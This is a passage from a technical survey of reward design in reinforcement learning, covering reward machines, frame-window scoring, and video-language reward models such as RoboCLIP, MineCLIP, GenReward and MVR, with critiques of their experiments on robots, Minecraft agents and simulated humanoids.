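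The problem also affects rewards that compare an attempt with a demonstration. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* that the correct reward for completing subgoals in order depends on the history, so no combination of single-frame measurements reproduces it.

### Reward machines

If the state lacks a record of the past, the designer can add one. Adding the whole history would work, but with ten distinguishable situations and 100 steps, there are $10^{100}$ possible histories. Most goals require far less information. For example, Thiébaux and colleagues describe a reward given only the first time a goal is achieved, which takes one extra bit to record whether that has already happened.

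Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general way of adding such memory. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states and a list of events that the agent can detect, such as picking up a coffee. At every step, a labelling function $L$ determines which events are taking place. The machine then moves from its current memory state $u$ to the next one,

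$$u' = \delta(u, L(s, a, s'))$$

and the reward for the step depends on $u$ as well as on what the agent did.

The running example in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) is an agent that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the agent reaches the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, the episode ends with a reward of 1. If it steps on a decoration in either state, the episode ends with a reward of 0. Reaching the office in $u_0$ has no effect. The same step into the office therefore earns 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent has already reached the coffee, so the reward is Markov with respect to position and machine state together, but not position alone.

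When $n$ subgoals must be completed in a fixed order, $n$ memory states and a final state are enough. If the agent may complete them in any order, the machine must track which ones are done, and that can take $2^n$ states. For example, fetching coffee and mail in either order before going to the office takes four states.

A reward machine has finite memory, so it can count to three or to ten, but not without limit. This matters little in a robot episode, since no event can happen more often than there are steps. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to specify objectives in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, but cannot express some objectives that temporal logic can. An objective of this kind is never falling over in an episode without end.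 A tiny chance of falling at each step makes a fall practically certain eventually, yet it hardly changes the discounted return. This limitation also mostly disappears when episodes have a time limit of a few hundred steps.

The bigger obstacle for camera-based rewards is the labelling function, which *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes as assigning truth values to events based on what the agent has just experienced. In a grid world, this function only has to look up the agent's position, but with a camera it has to determine from images whether, for example, the power is now off.

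A frame score could trigger the state machine's transitions. The machine would advance whenever the similarity to "the power switch is off" exceeded a threshold. This would preserve the order of events, which a sum of frame scores discards, but it couldn't detect anything that a single frame doesn't show. It also makes encoder errors more harmful, because one false detection puts the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. If the right frames score 0.30 and the wrong ones 0.28, there is little room for a threshold between them. Somebody also has to list the events and write the rules, which brings back some of the manual work that encoders were supposed to remove.

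### Why the policy may need memory too

A correct reward is of limited use if the agent can't tell which stage of the task it has reached. Suppose an agent has to carry coffee from the left end of a corridor to the office at the right end. It starts in the middle and observes only its position. To get the coffee, it has to move left from the cell next to it. After picking up the coffee, the agent steps back into that same cell, where a deterministic policy sends it left again, so it never delivers the coffee. A policy that acts partly at random would eventually deliver it, but only by wandering.

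Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give the policy the memory state as an additional input. The agent goes left in $u_0$ and right in $u_1$. This is an instance of a standard construction, which *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes for rewards written in a temporal logic. The environment state and the memory state together form a larger state on which the reward is Markov, so ordinary algorithms can search for the best policy there. In the original problem, that policy depends on history.

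Another option is to train a separate policy for each stage, but this can make the overall route longer. In one of the hierarchical methods of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the policy for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee station because it gets its reward sooner that way, even if another station lies on a shorter route to the office.

The policy needs the extra memory only when the current observation doesn't reflect an earlier event. If the agent can observe that it is carrying a cup, it can choose which way to go from that observation. Similarly, a running humanoid's joint angles and velocities usually reveal the phase of its stride.

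A trajectory score doesn't remove this requirement. A video encoder may be able to confirm from the recording that the power went off before the repair began, but the policy has to choose each action while the episode is still running. In experiments on Meta-World tasks, Huey and colleagues gave the policy the percentage of the episode that had passed, as a rough substitute for memory. With it, an agent can learn to use the switch in the first half of an episode and do the repair in the second, but it still cannot detect whether the first half went as planned.

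### Traces of the past

In practice, the limits on frame scores are often less severe than the argument so far suggests. A photograph of a sliced onion on a chopping board is good evidence that somebody sliced an onion. Because that evidence is visible in the scene, a reward machine isn't needed to store a record of the slicing. Huang and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theoretical analysis, that definite goal states can capture whether the agent has followed an instruction.

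A frame score can assess many cooking, assembly and tidying tasks from the traces they leave, as long as each step makes a lasting change that the camera can capture. Traces do not help when two orders of steps end in the same scene, as in the maintenance example, or when a later step erases the evidence, as when the robot opens a door and closes it again. Other traces are hidden from the camera, like a spoon in a closed drawer.

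A trace may also record less than the goal requires. A pill packet with two empty pockets shows how many pills are gone, but not how many hours passed between removing them. The sliced onion doesn't show whether the robot handled the knife safely, or whether it sliced the onion instead of fetching one already sliced. This missing information matters if the robot was supposed to learn slicing, but not if the instruction was only to have sliced onion ready for dinner.

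### Orders that physics enforces

Some tasks need no reward for following the right order because their steps can only be done in one order. In the Meta-World task Stick-Push, which Huey and colleagues use as an example of an ordered task, the robot must grasp a stick before pushing a bottle with it. If the bottle can't reach its target in any other way, an image of the bottle at the target is enough to specify the task, because every successful episode contains the steps in the right order.

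This argument covers prerequisites, but not orders imposed for safety or hygiene. A robot can physically work on a machine with the power on, which is why people write a protocol for turning it off first. The argument also holds only if there is no shortcut. If the robot could reach the bottle with its gripper, it might push the bottle directly and produce much the same final image.

Even where physics enforces the order and so determines which behavior is best, the agent may not find that behavior. Scoring only the last frame gives the robot no reward for picking up the stick. Scoring every frame may even discourage picking it up, if reaching for the stick produces images that look less like the goal than the starting position did.

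### A few frames at a time

Another option is to score short windows of consecutive frames. Two frames can show the direction of a movement and, if the time between them is known, its approximate speed. This is enough to score goals such as walking backwards, or putting a glass down gently if the camera's frame rate is high enough to capture the landing.

Scoring pairs of consecutive frames can also fix the running example, so that running earns more than standing still. Suppose a pair scores 0.30 if it goes from one pose to the other and 0.28 if the pose stays the same. Ten frames contain nine such pairs, so alternating between the poses earns 2.70 and holding one earns 2.52.

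Order becomes a problem again as soon as the events are farther apart than the window is long. Let A be a frame at the switch, B a frame at the machine, and N a frame in which nothing relevant happens. Here are two short episodes and the pairs of neighboring frames they contain:

| Episode | Pairs |
|---|---|
| N A N B N | NA, AN, NB, BN |
| N B N A N | NB, BN, NA, AN |

Both orders produce the same pairs of frames, so any undiscounted sum of pair scores is also the same. A two-frame window therefore cannot distinguish the orders if even one uneventful frame separates the switch from the machine. A longer window has the same problem when the gap is longer. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and the repair starts a minute after the robot has used the switch, the window has to cover about 600 frames.

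Windows also require a video encoder. The 3.2-second clips that S3D learned from are long enough to show a few strides but not most chores. If a goal's decisive events may happen at any point in the episode, the window has to cover the entire episode, which makes the score a trajectory score.

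## Scoring a whole episode with a video-language encoder

RoboCLIP rewards an agent once per episode, based on how similar the video of the whole attempt is to a written description or a demonstration of the task. Sontakke and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to train robots without writing a reward function or training an encoder on robot data. The original experiments do little to show whether its video-language encoder detects the direction of a movement or the order of two steps, because a final image would be enough to judge their tasks.

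### Comparing pairs of videos

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network to judge whether two videos show the same task. They used video partly because many goals depend on the past. Whether a robot has moved two objects apart, for example, depends on how close together they were at the start.

Their method, DVD, begins with a video encoder trained on Something-Something, a collection of about 220,000 clips of people performing 174 basic actions. The encoder stays fixed. A small network on top of it takes the embeddings of two videos and outputs the probability $R$ that they show the same task. Each training example consists of a video $d$, another video $d^+$ of the same task and a video $d^-$ of a different one, and the loss is

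$$-\log R(d, d^+) - \log\big(1 - R(d, d^-)\big)$$

About half of the videos show a robot, so the network has to learn that a gripper and a human hand can be doing the same thing. The labels also encourage it to learn direction, because pushing something from left to right and pushing it from right to left count as different tasks. The objects and rooms vary from clip to clip, so they help little in telling the two apart.

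Chen and colleagues used the score for planning. A second network predicts the video that would result from each of 100 candidate action sequences, DVD compares each predicted video with a person's demonstration, and the robot carries out one of the five best sequences. On three simulated tasks that were new to DVD, this method succeeded in 33% of trials when DVD had trained only on robot videos, and in 55% when it had also trained on videos of people performing nine other actions. Random actions succeeded in 20%. On a real robot in an unfamiliar scene, adding human training videos raised successes from 5 to 13 out of 20 trials at closing a toy kitchen door, and from 6 to 14 out of 20 at pushing a box of tissues to the left.

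DVD still needs labelled videos and dozens of robot demonstrations per task. RoboCLIP needs neither, because it uses the similarity between two embeddings directly.

### How RoboCLIP computes its reward

A camera records all 128 steps of an episode. The S3D encoder was trained on 32-frame clips, so the program keeps 32 of the 128 frames and crops them to 250 by 250 pixels. The encoder then turns these frames into one vector $z^v$ for the whole episode. The text encoder, if the task is a sentence, or the video encoder, if it is a demonstration, turns the task into a vector $z^d$ in the same space. The reward at the last step is the dot product $z^d \cdot z^v$, the measure of similarity that Miech and colleagues used to train the encoder, and the reward is zero at every earlier step.

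The agent then learns with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The video is used only to compute the reward, and the policy takes the simulator's state as input.

The score can miss information about time for two reasons. First, the encoder receives only one frame in four, so a very brief event, such as a hard knock, may fall between frames. Second, near the end of the network, S3D averages features from four positions in time into one. Each position's features are computed from many neighboring frames, so a movement within one of those stretches can affect them before the averaging. The order of two events at opposite ends of an episode is more likely to be lost.

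### Results with text, robot videos and human videos

Sontakke and colleagues compared RoboCLIP with GAIL and AIRL, two methods for learning from demonstrations. Both methods train a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's, and reward the agent for behavior that this network classifies as the expert's. GAIL and AIRL each received one demonstration, as simulator states instead of images. The states are an advantage over RoboCLIP, but a single demonstration is a severe handicap, since Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that these methods normally need many.

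The main measure was the task reward agents collected per episode before any training on that reward. The table combines the paper's results with the videos on its project page.

| Form of the goal | Tasks | Compared with GAIL and AIRL | What the trained robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Close a drawer, close a door, press a button | More than twice the task reward | Closed the drawer, but went to the door without closing it |
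| Video of the same robot | Move a kettle, open a sliding cabinet, open a hinged cabinet | Higher, as the other agents mostly didn't touch the objects | Completed the tasks |
| Animated or human video | Press a button, open a drawer, open a door | Two to three times the task reward | Just missed the button, and opened the drawer and door only partway |

In the paper's summary, Sontakke and colleagues report two to three times higher task success, but their charts show reward. The difference matters because dense task rewards also increase with partial progress, so an agent can earn twice the reward of a weak competitor without completing the task. They write in the paper that the agents trained on sentences completed their tasks, but on the project page they report that the robot trained on "robot closing black box" failed to finish closing the door.

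The RoboCLIP reward alone wasn't enough to teach the robot to push a coffee cup or open a faucet. The robot approached the object but didn't finish the task. Fine-tuning the policy on one robot demonstration, this time including the actions, raised the task reward by about 200% and made the combination competitive with FISH, another method for learning from very few demonstrations. However, somebody has to operate the robot to record those actions.

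The results are also best cases. RoboCLIP has no rule for when to stop training, so the researchers trained for a fixed number of steps and kept the version of the policy with the highest true task reward. That reward isn't available in a real kitchen, so a person would have to watch the robot and choose a version. Selecting the best version also hides whether an agent that keeps optimizing the similarity score eventually gets worse at the task.

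None of these tasks tests a temporally extended goal. Other researchers have since tested RoboCLIP on gaits and on subtasks with a fixed order.

### Copied movements

How the robot moves is more informative than its rewards. In the simulated kitchen, the robot swung its arm in a wide arc in the demonstration for the sliding cabinet. The trained policy swung the arm similarly, missed the cabinet on the first pass, then adjusted to reach the handle. In the demonstration for the hinged cabinet, the robot twirled its wrist. The policy also twirled the wrist and missed the handle, but opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

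Opening a cabinet doesn't require either flourish, and a final image of the open cabinet doesn't show them. A reward based only on that last frame would therefore not encourage the agent to copy an arc. The reward for the flourishes probably came from earlier frames, which makes them the paper's best evidence that the embedding carries information about motion.

The evidence is weaker on whether the embedding captures the order of the frames. A wide arc takes the arm through places that a direct path avoids, and a twirl puts the gripper at unusual angles. An encoder that registered only which postures occur, regardless of order, would also reward an agent for passing through them. A simple test would be to reverse the demonstration video. If its embedding barely changed, the reward would depend on the postures and not on their order. Sontakke and colleagues don't report this test, and their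 evidence consists of two examples without a measurement of how closely the movements match.

Another experiment suggests that the embedding keeps movements and objects partly separate. The researchers had a video of a robot pushing a button and wanted a reward for pushing a drawer shut, so they edited the embedding:

$$z = z_{\text{video}}(\text{pushing the button}) - z_{\text{text}}(\text{red button}) + z_{\text{text}}(\text{green drawer})$$

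An agent trained on similarity to this vector collected more task reward than one trained on the sentence alone, and more than one trained on the dense task reward. The second result is odd because the agents were scored on that same dense reward, so chance variation in training may explain some of the difference. The result concerns one task, and closing a drawer requires much the same push as pressing a button.

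Combining demonstrations can cause trouble if the embedding reflects how a robot moves. RoboCLIP did worse with two or four demonstrations than with one, and Sontakke and colleagues suspect this is because a blend of several embeddings need not match any successful attempt. Suppose two demonstrations of the same task have the embeddings (5, 0) and (0, 5), perhaps because one approaches from the left and the other from the right. An exact copy of the first has a dot product of 25 with the first and 0 with the second, or 12.5 on average. An episode with the embedding (3, 4), a vector of the same length, scores 15 and 20, or 17.5 on average. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for the mixture than for a correct copy of either demonstration, even though the mixture might hit the cabinet. Rewarding similarity to the closest demonstration would avoid this, because the copy would then score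 25 and the mixture 20.

### The comparison with a still image

Sontakke and colleagues also tested whether RoboCLIP needs video at all. They used CLIP to compare the last image of each episode with a description of the task, and used the similarity as the reward. Agents trained with this reward did very poorly. In the researchers' view, CLIP recognizes objects but has no information about the dynamics of motion and task completion, which a model gets from training on video.

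This may be correct, but the experiment can't show it, because several things changed at once and any of them could account for the result. CLIP is a different network from S3D, was trained on captioned images instead of narrated videos, and received one frame instead of 32. The form of the goal also seems to have changed, since the paper describes a sentence for CLIP and video demonstrations for the S3D variants.

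In these tasks, CLIP may have failed to recognize an open cabinet in a simulator's graphics. This is a more natural explanation than missing information about motion, because the last image shows whether the cabinet is open. Similarly, the humanoid that Rocamonde and colleagues trained with CLIP knelt far less reliably when they kept the simulator's original colors and camera.

A similar failure occurred in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) used ordinary CLIP to reward agents for handling farm animals and fighting monsters, and the agents never succeeded at any of the eight tasks. The researchers hypothesize that Minecraft's creatures look too different from real ones. Adding a misleading score can also make agents perform worse. In the spider-fighting task, agents succeeded 48% of the time when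 rewarded only for final success, but 0% of the time when CLIP's score was added to that reward.

Changing one thing at a time would give a clearer explanation of S3D's advantage over CLIP. A researcher could repeat the last frame 32 times as input to S3D, which would keep the encoder but remove the rest of the episode. Shuffling the 32 frames would keep their content but remove their order. Averaging CLIP's embeddings of all 32 frames would test whether CLIP does better with more images. If S3D rewarded shuffled episodes as highly as the originals, its advantage would not come from frame order.

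### Which action earned the score

Even a perfect trajectory score makes learning slow if it comes only once per episode. Suppose a robot closes a drawer by step 40 and waves its arm until step 128. The high score at the end doesn't distinguish the actions that earned it from the rest. The simplest learning rule would make all 128 actions more likely, including the waving. Over many episodes, the useful actions stand out because they occur more often in high-scoring episodes, but this takes far more episodes than learning from a reward at step 40.

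PPO reduces the problem with a second network that predicts the return from the current state. If the predicted return jumps when the drawer shuts, the actions just before the jump get the credit. This works when the current state is a good guide to the final score. The state may be a poor guide when the goal depends on order, such as switching a machine off before repairing it. If both orders end in the same state, the network predicts the same average of the good and bad scores for both. Goals like this most need a trajectory score, and the prediction is least helpful for them.

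A common remedy is to learn a reward for each step whose sum approximates the score of the episode:

$$R(\tau) \approx \sum_{t} \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) explains why researchers make this assumption. Without any structure in the score, an agent might have to try every possible trajectory, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With only two choices per step, 128 steps allow about $3 \times 10^{38}$ trajectories. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the assumption as still common.

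The per-step rewards come from a regression that minimizes the squared difference between their sum and the actual score. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several variants. The simplest divides the score equally among all the steps. Another fits the rewards of a random selection of steps to the score, which takes less computation but is less exact.

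Fitting per-step rewards that sum to the episode's score is sensible for closing a drawer, but for ordered subtasks it can lose the information about order that the score was supposed to add. Suppose the right order scores 1, the wrong order scores 0, and both episodes consist of the same state-action pairs. Any sum of per-step rewards is then the same for both. If they occur equally often in the training data, the best fit gives each a total of 0.5, so the agent receives no more reward for the right order than for the wrong one.

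RUDDER predicts the return with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory along the sequence, and divides the prediction among the steps. Since the memory can record that the power is already off, the same repair can receive different rewards in the two episodes. But RUDDER has to learn from examples what to remember, and an agent that has never followed the right order can't provide them.

Planning, as in DVD, largely avoids the problem. The planner compares complete action sequences and carries out one of the best, so it doesn't have to identify which action in a sequence was responsible. But it requires a network that predicts video accurately, and DVD planned only 20 steps ahead.

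### Scoring short windows in Minecraft

Another way to give earlier feedback is to score the last few frames at every step. Fan and colleagues did this in Minecraft with an encoder called MineCLIP, published a year before RoboCLIP. They started from CLIP's weights and continued training on 640,000 YouTube gameplay clips paired with their transcripts. While the agent plays, MineCLIP compares the latest 16 frames with the instruction.

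Scoring a 16-frame window at every step is practical with MineCLIP because it embeds each frame separately before combining the results. When the window moves forward by one frame, the program computes one new frame embedding and reuses the other 15. S3D processes all frames together, so it would have to reprocess the whole window at every step.

The researchers averaged the 16 frame embeddings in one version, which discards their order. In the other, they passed the embeddings through two layers of attention, which let the network relate frames to one another and use their order. This is a much cleaner comparison than the one between RoboCLIP and CLIP, because both versions use the same training videos, number of frames and type of frame encoder. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the twelve tasks.

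| Task | Attention | Average | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 |
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4 | 89.8 | none |

Attention did much better on tasks with animals, where the agent has to chase a moving target and act on it. Averaging did better at finding a portal, which a single frame can show. This fits the idea that frame order matters only for some goals, but the zombie result does not. The results also vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points for milking a cow and 41 for finding a portal with attention. Attention adds trainable layers as well as information about frame order, so the extra capacity may explain part of its advantage.

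How the program turned scores into rewards mattered about as much. For the animal tasks, Fan and colleagues computed the probability $P_t$ that the window matches the instruction rather than one of several alternatives, such as "milk a cow" when the task is to shear a sheep. With $N$ descriptions in total, the reward is

$$r_t = \max\left(P_t - \frac{1}{N},\, 0\right)$$

so the agent earns nothing for a match no better than chance. When they used $P_t$ itself as the reward, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero and success at milking one fell to 8.6%, although the encoder was the same. A researcher who had tested only the raw probability might have concluded that MineCLIP was useless for these tasks.

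Even when the score was good, agents rewarded with the raw probability learned to stare at motionless targets from a distance instead of approaching them. Rewarding the change in score from one step to the next worked better. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) instead smooths the MineCLIP score over 50 steps and rewards the agent only when the result exceeds its highest value so far in the episode, so an agent that stands still soon stops receiving reward. This reward depends on the past only through the previous maximum, which doesn't record what the agent did to reach it.

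Short windows ease the credit problem, but they can't connect events more than 16 frames apart. *Video-Language Critic*, a 2024 reward model, also gives frequent feedback, but its score is trained to rise over a successful episode.

### Comparing an episode with a generated video

RoboCLIP's results suggest that a video specifies a task better than a sentence does, but someone has to record the video. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenReward, which instead gives a video generator a starting image and a description of the task, and uses the resulting video as the demonstration.

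GenReward also uses a different encoder, the part of the video generator that compresses video so that the generator can work with it efficiently. It takes 16 frames from the agent's history and 16 from the goal video, compresses both, flattens each result into one long vector and computes the cosine between them. Because the vectors keep separate entries for different moments, the cosine compares the beginning of one video with the beginning of the other, and the end with the end. Reversing two subtasks therefore changes the score, which a plain average of frame embeddings would not guarantee. However, performing the right actions at a different pace can also lower the score.

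The program computes this score every 128 steps. With episodes of 256 steps, the agent gets two such scores per episode, so the credit problem remains. Wang and colleagues say that the video score alone is not enough to train a good policy, and they add two other rewards:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{video}} + \beta\, r_{\text{frame}} + r_{\text{env}}$$

Here $r_{\text{frame}}$ estimates how likely the current action is to lead to a goal image that CLIP selects from the generated video. The term $r_{\text{env}}$ is the simulator's task reward. GenReward therefore supplements a hand-written reward, whereas RoboCLIP is meant to replace one.

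Compared with using the dense task reward alone, the return rose from 398 to 822 at picking an object out of a bin and from 154 to 814 at placing one on a shelf. Removing the video score lowered performance on a pick-and-place task, so the score contributes something.

It is less clear whether the agent benefits from the process shown in the video. In the main experiments, the generator had learned from recordings of real robots, so its videos look different from the simulated table where the agent works. The researchers also tried faulty goal videos, in which objects jump from one place to another. With these, the return on the pick-and-place task was 574, compared with 796 for normal generated videos and 454 for the dense reward alone. About a third of the gain remained even though the demonstration was physically impossible, and this part may come from the other added reward or from features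 of the video that have little to do with how the task unfolds.

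## Motions and gaits

Running is a harder test for a video encoder than opening a cabinet, because no final image shows whether the robot ran. It is a *motion goal*, one that depends on the direction, speed or rhythm of change between frames. Simulated humanoids have learned to walk and run better with video-based rewards. But in the main experiments they also received a hand-written reward for speed, so it is unclear how much the encoder's ability to recognize movement contributed.

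### Direction, speed and rhythm

Two frames are enough to show direction and average speed, but detecting a change of speed requires three. If a foot is at 0 cm in one frame and 2 cm in the next, a third frame is needed to show whether it kept moving steadily, to 4 cm, or stopped at 2 cm. Detecting rhythm requires at least one full cycle, since a single step doesn't show which leg will take the next one. The frames also have to be close enough together. A camera that follows a runner and takes one picture per stride records the same pose every time.

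Engineers who write gait rewards by hand specify the rhythm explicitly. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, treat each foot as alternating between a swing phase in the air and a stance phase on the ground. Without the smoothing at the boundaries, their reward for one foot is

$$r(s, \phi) = \begin{cases} -\,\text{force on the foot} & \text{if } \phi \text{ is in the swing phase} \\ -\,\text{speed of the foot} & \text{if } \phi \text{ is in the stance phase} \end{cases}$$

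where $\phi$ is the position in the cycle, which runs from 0 to 1 and then starts again. The robot loses reward if a foot presses on the ground when it should be in the air, or moves when it should be planted. The other foot has the same reward with a time offset. With no offset, both feet leave the ground together and the robot hops. With an offset of half a cycle, the feet alternate and the robot walks or runs. Policies that learned from this reward in simulation also worked on Cassie, a real two-legged robot.

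Because the reward depends on the gait phase $\phi$ as well as on the robot's body, the policy receives a clock signal for each foot. With that signal, the policy needs very little other memory to produce a regular gait. *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025) still uses the same kind of swing and stance reward terms. A video-language reward would save the designer from writing these terms, but the encoder would then have to recognize the gait's rhythm.

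### Rewarding pairs of frames

*CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) rewards a robot arm for the movement between two consecutive frames. It splits each task into a list of phrases, such as "reach drawer handle", "hook drawer handle", "pull the drawer" and "drawer is opened". An altered CLIP model embeds the two frames together and matches the movement to the phrase with the most similar embedding. In a list of $n$ phrases, a match with phrase number $I$ earns a reward of $I/n$, so pulling the drawer earns 0.75 and having it open earns 1. A movement that fits none of the phrases earns no reward.

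CLIP normally takes one image, so Dang and Edelkamp duplicated the weights of its first layer and halved them to let it accept two frames. Before fine-tuning, the network therefore gives the same result for two frames as for their average, and swapping the frames changes nothing. It has to learn the difference between pushing and pulling from robot data. They collected 100,000 labelled pairs of frames per task, some of them from random or poorly trained policies, so the model would also learn to recognize unwanted movements.

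Dang and Edelkamp tested the reward on six Meta-World tasks with three training runs each. Agents did better with it than with the benchmark's own reward or with a fine-tuned CLIP model that compared single frames with a description of the goal. The second frame may not explain all of the improvement over CLIP, because the single-frame reward also lacked the intermediate steps. Agents did better still, sometimes by a wide margin, when the program worked out the movement from the simulator's state instead of from images. Dang and Edelkamp attribute this difference to prediction errors in the image model. The method also requires someone to write the list of phrases for every task.

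### How MVR turns video scores into a reward for every step

MVR uses longer stretches of video and leaves the encoder as it is. Luo and colleagues wanted feedback at every step without having to render and encode a video every time, so they train a small network to predict from the simulator's state what the video encoder would prefer. Training works as follows:

1. The program renders one in nine of the agent's episodes as a video, from one of four camera positions around the robot.
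2. ViCLIP, the video encoder built on CLIP, compares segments of 64 steps with a sentence such as "a humanoid robot running".
3. A network $f$, the relevance function, learns to score single states so that segments with a higher video score also have a higher average $f$.
4. The program keeps the ten best-scoring segments so far as a reference set.
5. At every step, the agent receives the task reward plus a term that compares the current state with the states in the reference set.

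The third step uses pairs of segments. If their video scores are $\psi$ and $\psi'$, the method takes the probability that the first is better to be $\sigma(\psi - \psi')$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The network predicts the same probability from its scores for the states:

$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} f(s) - \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{s'} f(s')\right)$$

The two sums run over the $n$ states of the first segment and the $n'$ states of the second. Training brings the prediction close to the video-based probability, so the network only has to learn which segments ViCLIP scores higher and by how much, not the exact scores. A second part of the loss reduces the influence of the camera angle by giving segments with similar videos similar state embeddings.

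The reward in the fifth step is

$$r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log \sigma(f(s) - f(s'))\big]$$

where $s'$ is a state from the reference set and $w$ is a weight that the researchers chose for each task from 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. They designed the added term to fade as the agent's behavior approaches its best episodes, so that the task reward takes over. On a sitting task, its average size late in successful episodes was indeed only about 23% of what it had been early in training. But the formula doesn't give zero at a match. If the current state scores the same as the reference states, the term is $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about −0.69, and the agent can still gain by raising $f$ further. The term also isn't a difference of potentials, the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless, so it can change which policy is best.

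### Why a score for single states can still reward running

The video encoder supplies the training labels, but the agent's reward comes from $f$, which takes one state at a time. Training compares only averages of $f$, which ignore the order of the states. If ViCLIP gave different scores to two segments containing the same states in different orders, $f$ could not learn the difference. MVR's video term is therefore a Markov reward and has the same limits as any other Markov reward.

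These limits matter less for gaits because a state contains more information than a picture. Luo and colleagues used *HumanoidBench* (2024), a collection of simulated humanoid tasks in which the robot's state consists of 151 numbers for the positions and velocities of its joints. A robot frozen in mid-stride has different joint velocities from one running through the same pose, so $f$ can give the runner a higher score. The velocities also show which leg is swinging forward.

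$f$ can't require the legs to alternate. Suppose it gives 0.5 to states in which the left leg swings forward and 0.4 to states in which the right leg does. The robot then gets the most reward by spending as much time as it can on the left leg's swing, perhaps with a limp, and only physics and the task reward limit how uneven the gait becomes. Siekmann and colleagues prevent this by including a clock in their reward, so that a swing at the wrong time reduces the reward.

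### Results on a simulated humanoid

Luo and colleagues trained agents on four tasks that involve moving and five that involve holding a pose. They compared MVR with VLM-RM, which scores single images, and RoboCLIP, which gives one video score per episode. All three used the same learning algorithm, TQC, and also received the task reward. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the return over three training runs, with the best of the four methods in bold. The maximum return is 1,000.

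| Task | MVR | VLM-RM | RoboCLIP | Task reward only (TQC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | **927 ± 2** | 535 ± 355 | 737 ± 195 | 511 ± 299 |
| Run | **749 ± 57** | 15 ± 1 | 501 ± 180 | 648 ± 187 |
| Climb stairs | 209 ± 166 | 45 ± 4 | 211 ± 56 | **283 ± 121** |
| Walk on slopes | **735 ± 143** | 163 ± 41 | 494 ± 22 | 515 ± 106 |
| Stand | **919 ± 29** | 729 ± 102 | 850 ± 109 | 577 ± 371 |
| Sit, fixed chair | **861 ± 19** | 294 ± 65 | 554 ± 245 | 822 ± 101 |
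| Sit, movable chair | **757 ± 109** | 323 ± 46 | 559 ± 192 | 512 ± 155 |
| Balance on a board, fixed pivot | 300 ± 58 | **654 ± 335** | 216 ± 18 | 257 ± 54 |
| Balance on a board, moving pivot | 96 ± 11 | **107 ± 25** | 97 ± 18 | 92 ± 11 |

Agents trained with the task reward alone learned the running task fairly well, but those that also received VLM-RM's image score did very poorly, with a return of 15. One would expect this if the image score rewards a frozen running pose, although the return doesn't show whether the robot froze or fell over.

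Compared with the task reward alone, the image score lowered the return by an average of 299 points on the four moving tasks and 31 points on the five poses. This supports the argument that single-frame scores work poorly for motion. The results give less support to the idea that MVR works because its encoder has learned about motion. MVR raised the return by an average of 166 points on the moving tasks and 134 on the poses, so it helped almost as much on tasks that required little movement.

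VLM-RM did best on both balancing tasks, which makes sense because balancing means holding a pose. But its result with the fixed pivot varied enormously between runs, and with the moving pivot all four methods scored about 100. Sitting is also a pose, but with the fixed chair the single-frame score cut the return from 822 to 294. Whether a task is static or dynamic is therefore a poor guide to how well a single-frame score will do.

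A high return doesn't prove that a gait is good. The running reward in *HumanoidBench* multiplies terms for head height, an upright torso, low control effort and forward speed, with the speed term reaching its maximum at 5 meters per second. None of the terms measures whether the legs alternate, so an odd gait could also produce a high return, like the backwards hopping of a controller in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*.

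The text prompts were also simple. Walking, climbing stairs and crossing slopes all used "a humanoid robot walking", which doesn't specify direction or speed. The task reward supplied both, so these experiments don't test whether ViCLIP can distinguish forward from backward movement or fast from slow.

On ten Meta-World tasks with five training runs each, the average success rate was 54% for MVR, 51% for RoboCLIP, 47% for VLM-RM and 44% for the task reward alone. These differences are small, and for most of the tasks, such as closing a window or placing a cube on a shelf, a final image can show whether the robot succeeded.

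### Other explanations for MVR's advantage

MVR and VLM-RM differ in more than the number of frames. VLM-RM's network learns to reproduce CLIP's scores directly instead of learning from pairs, and it has no reference set. The encoders also differ, but MVR's better results can't be due to a larger one, since its ViCLIP has 428 million parameters and VLM-RM's CLIP has 986 million.

In a fairer test, Luo and colleagues replaced the video scores in MVR with CLIP's image scores and found that performance fell. I would take this as moderate evidence for video if the encoder had stayed the same, but CLIP and ViCLIP are different encoders trained on different data.

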